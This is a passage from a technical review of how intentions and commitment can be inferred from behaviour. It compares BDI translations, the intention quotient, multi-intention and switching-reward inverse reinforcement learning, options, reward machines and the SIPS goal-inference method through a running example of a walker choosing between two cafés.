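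With these rewards, a walker who lands in cell 6 goes left, as on Monday. But they would also go left from cell 6 on a morning when they had nothing planned. Tuesday requires a different set of rewards. Simari and Parsons acknowledge this limitation, calling the policy a "snapshot" of the agent's state that may become invalid if the agent changes its intention.

They also describe a complete translation into a single policy. For every state, the modeller asks which intention the agent would adopt there and what it would do next, so the agent deliberates afresh in each state. In cell 6, a walker with equal preferences would adopt the intention of going to B, whatever they had chosen earlier. The complete translation therefore removes the persistence that made the intention useful. A modeller could preserve it by asking these questions separately for each combination of cell and target.

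Simari and Parsons present the complete translation as a theoretical result, since computing it would take at least as much work as solving the MDP directly. Intentions save computation because the agent avoids that work. Their later book, *Markov Decision Processes and the Belief-Desire-Intention Model*, compared the two kinds of agent on Tileworld, the grid where holes appear and disappear. The MDP agent did consistently better in small worlds, but not in worlds too large for it to solve exactly. An agent may therefore have good reason to keep its intentions even when no reward in the world favours the one it chose.

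### A preference that changes overnight

The third premise assumes that Monday's and Tuesday's walks show commitment. The walker may instead have preferred A by at least two steps' worth on Monday and B by as much on Tuesday. An observer could then fit a different reward function to each day, and each day's policy would depend only on the cell. Algorithms that infer several reward functions make this practical.

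More gusts of the same size wouldn't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict that the walker continues. Varying where the walker starts would help. If the walker always persists because of a strong preference that changes from day to day, and each café is the favourite equally often, they should go to A on half the mornings when they start in cell 6. If they like both cafés equally and persist because of a switching cost, they should go to B every time, apart from slips. A walker with changing preferences would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of going to B on ten such mornings in a row.

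The next table adds the mixed policy to the comparison. Here we assume no slips and set both the daily preference and the switching cost at three steps.

| Explanation | Starts in cell 6 with nothing decided | Sets out for A, then lands in cell 6 | Sets out for A, then lands in cell 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference that changes at random each morning | A on half the mornings | Continues to A | Goes to B |
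| Equal preferences and a switching cost | B | Continues to A | Goes to B |
| "Always left" or "always right", chosen at random each morning | A on half the mornings | Continues to A | Continues to A |

A pause after the gust may also help distinguish a commitment from a preference. Pauses made the players in Cheng and colleagues' study less persistent, but there is no obvious reason why a preference for one café over another would disappear within seconds.

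None of these tests would rule out the reductionist's explanation, which is that the walker forms a desire when it chooses A and loses that desire on arrival. The third premise still holds under this explanation, provided that "what it settled earlier" includes a desire formed when the walker chose A.

### Measuring intention from a policy

Given an agent's policy, an observer can ask how hard the agent is trying to reach a particular outcome. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, propose a measure called the *intention quotient*:

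ρ(*s*) = (P(*s*) − P_min(*s*)) / (P_max(*s*) − P_min(*s*)).

P(*s*) is the probability that the agent, starting in state *s*, will eventually reach the outcome under its own policy. P_max and P_min are the highest and lowest probabilities that any permitted policy could achieve. The quotient (P(*s*) − P_min) / (P_max − P_min) is 1 if the agent does everything it can to bring about the outcome and 0 if it does everything it can to avoid it. The denominator, called the *scope of agency*, measures how much influence the agent has over the outcome. If it is close to zero, even a high quotient is weak evidence. To judge a whole sequence of states, Cano Córdoba and colleagues average the quotients, giving more weight to states where the agent has more influence.

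They designed the measure to help assign responsibility for accidents. In their case study, a simulated car hits a pedestrian on a slippery road where a parked truck blocks the view. The car's quotient for hitting the pedestrian was 0.73, but its scope of agency was 0.18, below the 0.5 they required for a verdict. They therefore varied the road surface, the visibility and the pedestrian's caution. Over 21 scenarios, the average quotient rose to 0.84 and the scope of agency to 0.50, which they counted as evidence of intentional behaviour.

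They also compared this car with two others. Cano Córdoba (2025) explains in *Towards Responsible AI* that the first car was programmed to hit the pedestrian if it had the chance, the second ignored the pedestrian and the third drove cautiously. The cars' final quotients were 0.86, 0.53 and 0.14 respectively, so the measure ranked them correctly, but no one has yet tested whether it agrees with people's judgements of intention.

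On the street, the result depends on how the observer describes the policy. In the best description that uses only the cell, the walker is equally likely to step towards either café in cells 4, 5 and 6, and outside those cells walks directly to the café on that side. If there is no more wind, this walker reaches A with probability 0.75 from cell 4, 0.5 from cell 5 and 0.25 from cell 6. These are also the quotients for A, since the walker is able to reach either café. By the thresholds in the case study, the walker would be acting intentionally towards A in cell 4 and non-intentionally in cell 6. If the policy also includes the target, the quotient for A is 1 throughout Monday's walk and 0 throughout Tuesday's.

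Cano Córdoba and colleagues assume policies without memory, but note that their definitions extend to policies with memory. For a policy with a limited number of memory states, the computation needed for P grows in proportion to that number. They also suggest using IRL to obtain a policy when the observer can't inspect the agent. But if the IRL method returns a policy that depends only on the cell, the commitment is lost before anyone computes the quotient.

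A high quotient isn't specific to commitment either. A walker who strongly prefers A and a walker who has only settled on it both have a quotient of 1 on Monday. The 2023 paper suggests reading the quotient as a measure of commitment, but acknowledges that it doesn't model reconsideration over time. Cano Córdoba's 2025 thesis adds a definition that includes time. An agent is committed to an outcome if, from some point in the sequence on, its quotient stays above a threshold whenever the outcome is still feasible and not yet almost certain. This resembles Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal, with probabilities in place of beliefs.

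As written, the definition is too easy to satisfy, because the point from which the quotient must stay high can be the last state of the sequence. A walk that ends in B would then count as showing commitment to A, since A is out of reach by then and the condition no longer applies. Fixing the starting point in advance would solve this, but a lasting preference would still count as a commitment.

Two other definitions from 2024 also leave out persistence. In *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024), an observer attributes an intention to an agent in a given state if the agent's probability of fulfilling the corresponding desire exceeds a "commitment threshold". Despite the name, this depends only on the agent's present state. The observer would attribute the same intentions to a walker in cell 6 whether the walker had just arrived from home or had been on the way to A.

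*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines the intention with which an agent chooses its whole policy. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other policy would have been just as good had that outcome been guaranteed. For example, a recommender system that shows addictive content intends the user to watch, because it wouldn't need that content if the user were certain to watch anyway. This separates aims from side effects. A walker who gets wet on the way to A doesn't intend to get wet, because they would still have to walk there if getting wet were guaranteed. But the definition only concerns why an agent chose its policy, so explaining why it doesn't choose again after a gust would require a separate account.

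### Rewards that explain everything

Once the state can include the whole past, an observer can write, for any behaviour, a reward function that makes it optimal. Suppose the function gives a reward of 1 for each step the walker actually took, given everything that had happened before it, and 0 for any other step. Monday's and Tuesday's walks are then optimal, but a similar function would make the path of a drunk who wanders up and down all night optimal too. The claim that some reward function expresses commitment is therefore trivial if rewards can depend on whole histories.

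Abel and colleagues leave such rewards out of their analysis for related reasons. In economics, biology and psychology, a reward usually stands for the immediate worth of a state of affairs. There are also too many possible histories for them to be a reasonable basis for learning. Ten steps, each left or right, already make 1,024 possible sequences, without counting the gusts.

The objection holds for unrestricted histories, but a target and a switching cost are far more restrictive, and they predict behavior in situations the observer has not seen. Suppose the observer has inferred from gusts on the old street that *k* is 5, and an equally good café then opens in cell 8. A walker in cell 6 who is heading for A should continue, because the new café would save only four steps. A walker who starts in cell 6 without having chosen a target should go to the new café. The reward function that rewards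 past steps makes no prediction for either walker, because neither situation is in its list.

Requiring one reward function to work in several environments is a demanding test. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each environment even though no single function works in all of them. An observer who fits a new reward function to every street or every day avoids this test and learns little about the next street or day.

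The target needs restrictions as well. If it could change at any time without penalty, the observer could explain any walk by saying that the target was A before every step left and B before every step right. This would be no better than rewarding the walker for whatever steps they took. The explanation becomes informative when changes of target are penalized or rare, and when the observer estimates the penalty or frequency from some walks and tests the estimate on others. Even a successful estimate of *k* would not show whether it measures the effort of thinking again, a dislike of turning back or a commitment in Bratman's sense.

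## Reward inference with several or changing rewards

Several extensions of IRL add a hidden variable much like the walker's target, and most of their developers call it an intention. In some models it lasts for a whole episode, while in others it can change at any step, with a probability that may depend on what has happened. These rules determine how closely the variable resembles an intention in Bratman's sense, because they specify what makes it persist or end.

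### One reward per episode

A driver may head carefully for the shops one day and rush to a meeting the next. If an observer fits one reward function to both trips, it may describe neither. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, assume instead that there are *K* reward functions and that each trajectory (one recorded trip or walk) follows one of them. The observer knows neither the rewards nor which trajectories share one, so the method uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between the two problems:

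1. Begin with *K* random reward functions, and give each a share ρ of the trajectories.
2. For every trajectory *i* and reward function *j*, calculate the probability that *i* belongs to *j*: *z*ᵢⱼ = ρⱼ × Π πⱼ(*a* | *s*) / *Z*. Here πⱼ is the Boltzmann-rational policy for reward *j*, the product runs over the steps of the trajectory, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1.
3. Set each share ρⱼ to the average of *z*ᵢⱼ over all trajectories, and refit reward *j* to the trajectories, weighting each one by *z*ᵢⱼ.
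4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

This method can handle Monday's and Tuesday's walks, which no single reward for cells and steps could make both optimal. Suppose the two current reward functions, A and B, each have a different café as the goal, with β = 1 and equal shares. Monday's walk contains seven steps to the left. Each is e² times as likely under A as under B, so the odds that the walk belongs to A are e¹⁴ to 1, or more than a million to one. The odds that Tuesday's walk belongs to B are the same.

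An "intention" in this method is a reward function that holds for a whole trajectory, because the model has no way to end it sooner. Each morning the walker draws a new one according to the shares, regardless of where they start. The model therefore predicts that a walker starting from cell 6 will go to A on half of those mornings, although someone who likes both cafés equally should go to B from there.

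The method also can't represent a change of mind. Suppose a walker takes three steps left, turns round in cell 2 and takes eight steps right to B. The odds favour B by e¹⁰ to 1, or about 22,000 to 1. The observer has to treat the first three steps as mistakes, and those steps will distort the reward for B when the observer refits it.

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested their reward-fitting method on a 16-by-16 grid where 30 per cent of moves did not go as intended. With 30 or more trajectories, its policies earned more reward than those of six other methods. The test used one simulated expert with one reward, so it supports the fitting in step 3 but not the grouping. According to *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), one team used the approach in 2020 to sort students into types from 17 discrete features of their learning behaviour, but most work on multiple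 intentions still can't handle large continuous state spaces.

### An unknown number of rewards

An observer rarely knows *K*, the number of groups. In 2012, Choi and Kim avoided choosing it by combining Bayesian IRL with a Dirichlet process, a prior that allows any number of groups. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) combines the closely related Chinese restaurant process with neural networks. All groups share one network that describes the states, and each new group adds a small network for its own rewards.

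Under this prior, a new trajectory joins an existing group with probability proportional to the group's size, or starts a new group with probability proportional to a constant α. If the observer has seen six walks to A and three to B, and α is 1, the prior probabilities for the next walk are 60 per cent for A's group, 30 per cent for B's and 10 per cent for a new one. The observer then updates these probabilities using the steps of the walk. This helps if a third café opens, but each walk is still assumed to have a single reward from start to finish.

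Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reverse the usual order by grouping trajectories first and then inferring a reward for each group. They group the trajectories by similarity, using a network trained to place similar ones close together. In one test, a simulated arm had to bring its fingertip to a target. They trained six expert policies and recorded 100 demonstrations of each. The method found 12 groups because it separated the two ways each expert had reached its target, with the elbow bent up or down.

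These 12 groups are closer to plans than to goals. The true reward depended only on the fingertip, but each inferred reward also penalised the other elbow position. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, the distance between the inferred and true rewards averaged 0.71. Another method, which was given the number of groups (six) and labels for a few demonstrations, scored 0.62. When Mone and colleagues combined the two rewards for each target by taking the larger value in each situation, the distance fell to 0.54. An observer who accepted a single inferred reward as correct would conclude that the true reward penalised bending the elbow the other way, much as the observer on the street concludes that the walker prefers A.

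### Rewards that switch within an episode

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, let the reward change during a trajectory. Their method, HIQL, assumes a hidden intention *z* at every step, with one reward function for each value of *z*. The intentions form a Markov chain:

P(*z*ₜ = *j* | *z*ₜ₋₁ = *i*) = Λᵢⱼ.

The table Λ contains the probability of moving from each intention to each other one, and its diagonal contains the probabilities of staying. The observer estimates the entry for intentions *i* and *j* by dividing the expected number of moves from *i* to *j* by the expected number of steps that began in *i*. These counts are expected values because the observer never sees the intentions directly.

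Suppose a person on the street intends to go to either A or B, and keeps the same intention from one step to the next with probability 0.95. The probability of keeping it for seven further steps is 0.95⁷, or about 70 per cent, and an intention lasts 20 steps on average.

This gives the observer a definite way to treat the gust. With equal priors and β = 1, the first step left raises the probability of A to 0.88. Before the next step, the observer allows for a change of intention:

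0.95 × 0.88 + 0.05 × 0.12 ≈ 0.84.

The move left from cell 6 then raises the probability to 0.98. The planner-based methods had no rule for whether to carry over the earlier probability or start again. In the switching model, this is determined by a number the observer can estimate.

It also handles the walker who turns round in cell 2. After two steps back, the probability of B is 0.79, while a model with one goal per walk would still give A a probability of 0.88.

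However, a constant switching probability does not depend on how many steps have passed, whether there has been a gust, or whether the agent has reached the café. The model therefore leaves out the rule that an agent stops pursuing a goal once it has achieved it.

In Zhu and colleagues' simulation, an agent on a five-by-five grid headed for one corner, but each time it hit a barrier it had a 30 per cent chance of changing its policy, usually to return to its starting point. If it was still going at the eighth step, it had a 50 per cent chance of giving up. HIQL closely recovered the average course of these changes from 1,024 trajectories. It could identify the changes from the agent's later moves, but it did not represent their causes, because Λ has no entry for barriers or for the eighth step.

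Zhu and colleagues also applied HIQL to recordings of mice in a dark labyrinth with 127 junctions and end points. For thirsty mice, a model with two intentions, which they named "thirsty" and "tired", best balanced fit and simplicity. The first intention led the mice to the water and the second led them back to the entrance. Switches from thirsty to tired were more likely than the reverse. These intentions look more like desires that rise and fall than plans the mice had settled on.

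In another experiment, nine mice chose between two spouts. Only one gave water at a time, and the experimenters periodically switched which one. The inferred intentions were "exploitation", "disengaged" and "exploration". A mouse in the exploration state tended to pick the spout it had not just chosen, whether or not its last choice had given water. This intention is a strategy, whereas the same mathematical variable stood for a motive in the other experiment.

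### Rewards that drift

Motives such as thirst may change gradually. In 2022, Zoe Ashwood and colleagues introduced a model for this in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*. The reward at time *t* is a weighted sum of a few fixed maps, each showing how rewarding every location is for one purpose:

Rₜ(*s*) = Σ *w*ₖ(*t*) *m*ₖ(*s*).

The weights follow a random walk, so each equals its previous value plus a small random change. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) also recovers rewards with weights that vary over time.

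A drifting reward changes slowly, so it persists until enough small changes accumulate. This suits a mouse that becomes less thirsty, but not a walker who picks between equally good cafés. To continue left from cell 6, the walker would have to value A at least two steps more than B. If the difference in value starts at zero and typically changes by half a step at a time, the probability that it rises above two in a single change is about 0.003 per cent. If the difference started at three instead, the walker would have preferred A all along.

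HIQL predicted behaviour better than Ashwood and colleagues' method on both the grid and the labyrinth, and Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that intentions change in steps. This evidence is limited because the simulated agent was designed to change abruptly. HIQL also predicted better on the grid when both methods used only one intention, so some of its advantage came from how it fits rewards.

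### What triggers a switch

Ng and Russell asked in 2000 whether an observer could find "locally consistent" rewards for behaviour that no single reward explains. In 2015, Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions*, answered with a model in which the probability of switching depends on what the agent encounters. With two reward functions, it is

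P(switch in *s*) = exp(ω · φ(*s*)) / (1 + exp(ω · φ(*s*))),

where φ(*s*) lists features of the situation and ω their weights, which the observer learns.

Their example is a driver who is taking the highway to lunch when a toll comes into effect. Suppose ω · φ is −3 plus the toll in dollars. The driver then abandons the highway with a probability of 5 per cent if there is no toll and 50 per cent if the toll is three dollars. Unlike a constant rate, this model shows when the driver is more likely to reconsider.

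Nguyen and colleagues treat the driver's two routes as two intentions with different rewards. But a driver who always wanted a quick, cheap trip to lunch would also leave the highway when the toll appeared. The driver's plan would change, but the reward and the goal would stay the same. An observer who already includes money in the reward may therefore not need to infer a switch between rewards.

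Nguyen and colleagues also compute the policy for each reward in advance, without allowing for later switches between rewards, because the agent can't know which features it will meet. The agent therefore acts on each intention as though it will last. People treat a settled plan in a similar way, but this approach can't model Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast because he expected to change his mind.

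In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) similarly make the switching probability depend on both the current intention and the current state, P(*z*ₜ₊₁ | *z*ₜ, *s*ₜ). Their method, SWIRL, also lets the reward depend on recent locations. This matters in the labyrinth because the water port gave a drink at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that had just drunk had reason to leave.

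They divided the recordings into 238 trajectories of 500 steps and compared versions with and without each kind of dependence. In the full version, visits to the port consistently came near the end of a "water" segment. The other versions often switched rapidly between segments and produced some water segments in which the mouse never visited the port. State-dependent switching can therefore reproduce an animal's tendency to stop pursuing a goal once it succeeds, which a constant switching rate can't.

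The result held only partly for mice wandering in an empty arena. Ke and colleagues modelled 159 sequences of the mice's behaviours, such as grooming and sniffing. Letting switches depend on the current behaviour improved predictions, but letting rewards depend on the previous behaviour made them worse. They suggest this happened because they had merged repeated behaviours, which removed information about time.

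### Switching that depends on the past

*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) presents PRISM, a method that assigns a probability to each intention using a recurrent neural network, which carries forward a summary of earlier steps. This history matters because two mice in the same place may have been searching for water for very different lengths of time.

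They first tested it on an agent that becomes frustrated. A counter *c* rises by one at each barrier. The agent changes intention with probability min(0.15*c*, 0.9), and the counter resets to zero when it does. The table shows the probability that the agent still has its original intention under this rule and under the constant 30 per cent chance of switching in Zhu and colleagues' simulation, assuming that the agent can switch only when it hits a barrier.

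| Barriers hit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant chance of switching | 70% | 49% | 34% | 24% | 17% |
| Rising frustration | 85% | 60% | 33% | 13% | 3% |

The two agents are about equally persistent after three barriers. The frustrated agent is more persistent before that and much less afterwards, which seems more natural for someone who tries again a few times before giving up.

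PRISM recovered the agent's values slightly better than HIQL, with an average error of 2.40 against 2.51 for the "goal" intention and 5.60 against 6.12 for "abandon". A method with only one reward had a lower error than either for "goal" (2.06) but a higher one for "abandon" (6.74). Remembering the past therefore helped only modestly, even though the test was built to require it.

In the labyrinth, PRISM's log-likelihood on new trajectories was −0.65 per step, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. This means PRISM typically gave the mouse's actual move a probability of 52 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for SWIRL. But the network's input at each step includes the move the mouse makes at that step, so PRISM can weight the intentions using the action it is supposed to predict. This may explain some of its lead. Sheng and colleagues also added penalties for rapid changes of intention in this experiment,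 so the persistence of the inferred intentions is partly due to those penalties.

They then applied PRISM to videos of people operating a robot arm by remote control. Without labels, it divided the recordings into approaching or leaving an object, grasping, carrying and idling. Predictions kept improving as they allowed more intentions, up to the maximum of six they tried, but with five or more the segments became too short to interpret. Grasping and carrying are successive steps in one plan, and the person presumably intended the whole sequence from the start. A model that switches intentions between these steps has no variable for the intention to carry out the whole plan.

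### Sub-goals and options

In 2012, Bernard Michini and Jonathan How divided demonstrations into smaller pieces. In their model, each step is directed at one of several *sub-goals*, such as a doorway on the way to a room, and the data determine how many there are. For example, a walk to a postbox and then to a café would have two sub-goals.

The prior depends little on the order of the steps, however. Suppose a walk contains ten steps towards the postbox followed by ten towards the café. Under the restaurant rule with α = 1, the next step has a prior probability of 10/21 of belonging to each sub-goal, although the walker left the postbox ten steps ago. Zhu and colleagues note that models of this type represent persistence poorly and often switch rapidly between redundant states. In 2014, Surana and Srivastava addressed this with a "sticky" model, which assumes persistence by giving extra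 prior weight to keeping the same reward.

Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced *options* in 1999. An option consists of the states where it can start, a policy to follow, and an explicit rule for ending, which gives the probability *h*(*s*) of stopping in each state *s*.

For the option "go to A", the policy is to step left, and *h* is 1 in cell 0. The value of *h* in other states determines the kind of commitment. If *h* is 0 everywhere else, the walker is blindly committed. If the state records whether A is open and *h* is also 1 when A has closed for good, the walker is single-minded. If *h* rises when a better offer appears at B, the walker is open-minded. Options can therefore express Rao and Georgeff's three rules in a form that yields probabilities.

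In hierarchical IRL, the observer infers a reward for each option, or for the choice between them. The observer must explain the stopping rule separately. If the cafés have equal rewards, a walker who lands in cell 6 has a reason to continue "go to A" only if there is a switching cost or a limit on when they may stop. This question doesn't arise for many option-discovery methods because, as Sheng and colleagues point out, they recover policies or skills without rewards. Sheng and colleagues describe PRISM as a kind of "inverse option discovery", but PRISM learns when intentions change without learning a stopping rule for each one.

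### Reward machines

A reward machine has a finite set of stages. Events move the machine between stages, and the reward depends on the current stage. For a walker who has to visit A and then B, the first stage gives a reward for reaching A. Reaching A also moves the machine to the second stage, which gives a reward for reaching B.

Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, infer such machines from behaviour alone, whereas earlier methods required observed rewards. Topper and colleagues add the history to each demonstration, define a prior over possible machines, and search for the most probable one with modified simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck on one that is only locally best. They report that their method compares favourably with one limited to rewards of 0 and 1.

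A machine could represent the committed walker by using the target as its stage and setting that stage from the day's first step. But the machine changes stage only when it registers an event, so a slip or a later decision would leave it in the wrong stage. It is better suited to recording that someone has posted a letter than that they have decided to post one.

### What a switching probability leaves out

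Suppose an observer has seen many gusts carry a walker from cell 4 to cell 6, and the walker kept their target 95 per cent of the time. A Markov chain with a staying probability of 0.95 and a switching cost of five steps with β = 1 both fit these observations. The table shows what these two models and the model with one reward per walk predict in new situations. In the first two models, each reward assigns value to only one café, and both rewards are equally common.

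| Model | Keeps A after a gust to cell 6 | Keeps A after a gust to cell 8 | Chooses A from cell 6 with nothing decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward per walk | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Constant switching probability | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| Switching cost of five steps | 95% | 27% | 12% |

The chain describes how often the walker changes target but not why, so it gives the same prediction when the gust is larger. *Implications of hierarchical Markov models of behavior* (2026) makes the same point about models of animals, which describe the transition probabilities but don't explain them. It suggests adding the assumption that the animal maximises some internal reward. If the probability of changing target depended on the cell, as it does in SWIRL, it could be different for cell 8, but the observer would first have to see some gusts that reach that cell.

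A pause, which made Cheng and colleagues' players less persistent, raises the same problem. An observer could add "there was a pause" as a feature to Nguyen and colleagues' formula and learn its weight, but could not have predicted from the formula that the weight would be positive.

All these models easily reproduce one behaviour on the list, the walker finding another way to A when roadworks block the pavement, because each reward comes with a policy for every cell. For the same reason, none of them represents an incomplete plan, such as that of someone who has decided to visit Paris next spring but has no policy yet for choosing a train.

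The switching models also allow only one intention at a time, so they can't represent a lecturer who intends to speak in Amsterdam and buy milk on the way home. They also rule out intending to speak in Amsterdam and attend a meeting in Paris at the same hour, which seems right. To allow the first combination and exclude the second, the observer would have to represent what each intention requires and check whether the lecturer could do both.

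## Inferring the plan itself as a hidden state

In a model that switches between rewards, the agent has an action for every cell, so it never follows a plan that could run out or go wrong. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, added such a plan to the observer's model. Their method, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), combines a symbolic planner with Bayesian inference. It assumes that an agent plans a short way ahead, carries out that plan, and then plans again. The observer infers the goal and the plan together. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call these partial plans "intentions" and cite Bratman.

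### An agent that plans a little at a time

The observer assumes that behaviour arises as follows, where "~" means "drawn at random from":

- goal: *g* ~ P(*g*)
- plan: *p*ₜ ~ P(*p*ₜ | *s*ₜ, *p*ₜ₋₁, *g*)
- action: *a*ₜ ~ P(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ, *p*ₜ)
- next state: *s*ₜ₊₁ ~ P(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

A further line allows for errors in what the observer sees. The second line is the new one, because it makes the current plan depend on the previous plan. If the previous plan includes an action for the present time and state, the agent keeps the plan and does no more planning. If the plan has run out, or the agent is in a state the plan does not cover, the agent searches for a new stretch of plan and adds it to the old one.

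How far ahead the agent looks depends on a random search budget, the number of states it examines before it stops. The budget follows a negative binomial distribution, which counts the successes before the *r*th failure when each trial succeeds with probability *q*. With the values Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used in most tests, *q* = 0.95 and *r* = 2, the average budget is 2 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 38 states.

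The search is a noisy version of A\*, a standard planning algorithm. A\* ranks each state by *f* = *c* + *h*, where *c* is the cost of reaching it and *h* is a quick estimate of the remaining cost. Ordinary A\* always examines the state with the lowest *f* next. The noisy version picks a state with probability proportional to exp(−*f*/γ), where γ is the amount of noise, not a discount factor. When the budget runs out, the agent adopts the plan that leads to the last state it picked. That state usually looks promising, but it may not be the goal.

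On the street with two cafés, a walker in cell 5 searching for a route to B can examine cell 6, with *f* = 1 + 4 = 5, or cell 4, with *f* = 1 + 6 = 7. If γ = 0.1, as in the tests, the odds for cell 6 are e²⁰ to 1, or nearly 500 million to 1. A single step left is therefore almost conclusive evidence for A, whereas in the Boltzmann model with β = 1 it raises the probability of A only to 0.88. Agents in SIPS go wrong mainly because they stop searching too soon, and they rarely take a wrong step by accident.

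### Keeping many hypotheses in play

To compute the exact probability of each goal, the observer would have to sum over every plan the agent might have made. SIPS instead uses a particle filter, which keeps a limited set of weighted hypotheses ("particles") and updates them as observations arrive.

1. Draw the particles. Each one consists of a goal and, at first, an empty plan.
2. At each time step, extend a particle's plan if it has run out or does not cover the particle's state. Then move the particle's imagined agent one step along its plan.
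3. Multiply the particle's weight by the probability of the new observation, given where the imagined agent is.
4. If a few particles hold most of the weight, copy the heavy ones and drop the light ones.
5. Optionally, revise some particles. The observer can try a goal close to the agent's present position, or replan from about the moment when the imagined path left the observed one.

The probability of a goal is the total weight of the particles that have it. The observer treats each coordinate of the agent's position as uncertain, with a standard deviation of a quarter of a cell. A particle that places the agent one cell away from the observed position therefore has its weight reduced by a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000, compared with one that places the agent correctly, but it is not ruled out.

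This saves a lot of computation because the observer never works out a complete policy or plan for each goal in advance, and has to extend only a few of the hypothetical plans at any moment.

### An agent that turns back for a key

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues illustrate the method with a puzzle called Doors, Keys & Gems, in which an agent walks through a maze to collect one of three gems. Each key opens one door and is then used up. In one example, the agent wants the blue gem but sets out without a key it will need for the second door on the way.

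At first the observer can't tell which of the three gems is the agent's goal. The agent then picks up a key that it would not need for the red gem, and the yellow gem becomes the most probable goal. Yellow becomes even more probable when the agent passes a second key and unlocks the first door, since an agent with a complete plan for the blue gem would have taken both keys. After about 17 steps the agent turns back towards the second key, and blue becomes the most probable goal.

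A particle with the blue gem as its goal can account for the whole path. Its first partial plans lead through the first door because the search stopped early and the estimate *h* ignored doors when measuring distance. When the plan runs out, the next search finds that another door is in the way and the agent has to fetch a key. A particle with the yellow gem as its goal provides no comparable explanation for why the agent turns back.

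The two older approaches were slower to recognise the goal. Bayesian IRL, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' main baseline, assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent, which may undo its last step by mistake whatever its goal, so yellow remained the most probable for some time after the agent had turned. A planner-based recogniser adapted from Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method penalised blue because the whole path was much longer than the best one.

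In another example, the agent uses its only key on the first of the doors guarding the blue gem and can get no further. SIPS still identified blue as the goal. The IRL baseline favoured red, and the planner-based recogniser went back to equal probabilities, since it assumes the agent can always reach its goal.

### The 2020 tests

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people (five, according to the appendix) to judge the agent's goal on ten paths, six of which were inefficient or ended in failure. The correlation with people's average judgements was 0.89 for SIPS and 0.51 for Bayesian IRL. For the path with the forgotten key, the figures were 0.99 and 0.80. The result suggests that people allow for poor planning when they interpret others. But this was a small pilot study, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed the paths to include the kind of failure their model explains.

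A larger test covered four domains. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after a quarter and after three quarters of the path, and its average computing time per step.

| Domain (candidate goals) | SIPS | IRL | IRL given the paths | SIPS, seconds | IRL, seconds | IRL given the paths, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3) | 53% → 67% | 33% → 92% | 42% → 86% | 2.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
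| Doors, Keys & Gems (3) | 74% → 74% | 33% → 33% | 44% → 80% | 0.9 | 154 | 7.0 |
| Block Words (5) | 78% → 91% | 42% → 56% | 73% → 96% | 4.2 | 64 | 2.1 |
| Intrusion Detection (20) | 65% → 87% | 5% → 5% | 94% → 100% | 28 | 1,069 | 6.0 |

The ordinary IRL baseline computed values by sampling states at random. This worked in the small Taxi domain, but the baseline did no better than guessing in Doors, Keys & Gems and in Intrusion Detection. The second IRL baseline was given the test paths in advance, which a real observer would not have, and concentrated on the states along them. It was more accurate than SIPS in all four domains after three quarters of the path, although SIPS was more accurate in three of them after a quarter. Much of ordinary IRL's low accuracy therefore came from the difficulty of computing values in large domains, not from the assumption that agents are Boltzmann-rational.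 The run times are only roughly comparable because the two methods ran in different programming languages on different computers.

The adapted planner-based recogniser was usually the most accurate. On imperfect paths in Block Words and Intrusion Detection, it ranked the true goal first in every case, but in Intrusion Detection it took 330 seconds per step, compared with 27 for SIPS.

SIPS also had an advantage on the imperfect paths because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues generated them with the same agent model and settings that SIPS assumed. They therefore also tested it on paths from five people. After three quarters of the path, it ranked the true goal first 79 per cent of the time in Doors, Keys & Gems and 73 per cent of the time in Block Words.

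### What this agent is committed to

The agent draws its goal once and never changes it. It keeps pursuing the blue gem even after making the gem unreachable, which Rao and Georgeff call blind commitment.

Its commitment to a plan is weaker, but only an unexpected state reopens the plan, regardless of the possible gain. Suppose a walker's search missed a short cut through an alley. As long as everything goes as planned, the walker will pass the alley without considering it, however much time it would save. If an unexpected tram pulls up, the walker searches again and may take it, but only to the café they were already heading for. An unexpected pigeon on the pavement would also trigger a new search if the modeller had included pigeons in the state.

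These plans are incomplete in a different way from Bratman's. The person planning a spring trip to Paris has settled a distant step and left the nearer ones open. A SIPS agent instead settles its goal and its next few steps and leaves the steps in between open, so it can't book the train first and decide later how to get to the station.

On the street, suppose the walker's goal is A and the search from cell 5 finds the full plan of five steps to the left. The walker takes the first step, and the gust carries them to cell 6, which the plan doesn't cover. They search again, still for A, and find a plan of six steps to the left. In the model, the walker therefore continues to A after every such gust, whereas 70 per cent of players in Cheng and colleagues' first experiment kept to their original restaurant.

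This prediction depends only on the fixed goal, not on the hidden plan. On the street, SIPS therefore makes the same predictions as the mixed policy that picks "always left" or "always right" each morning.

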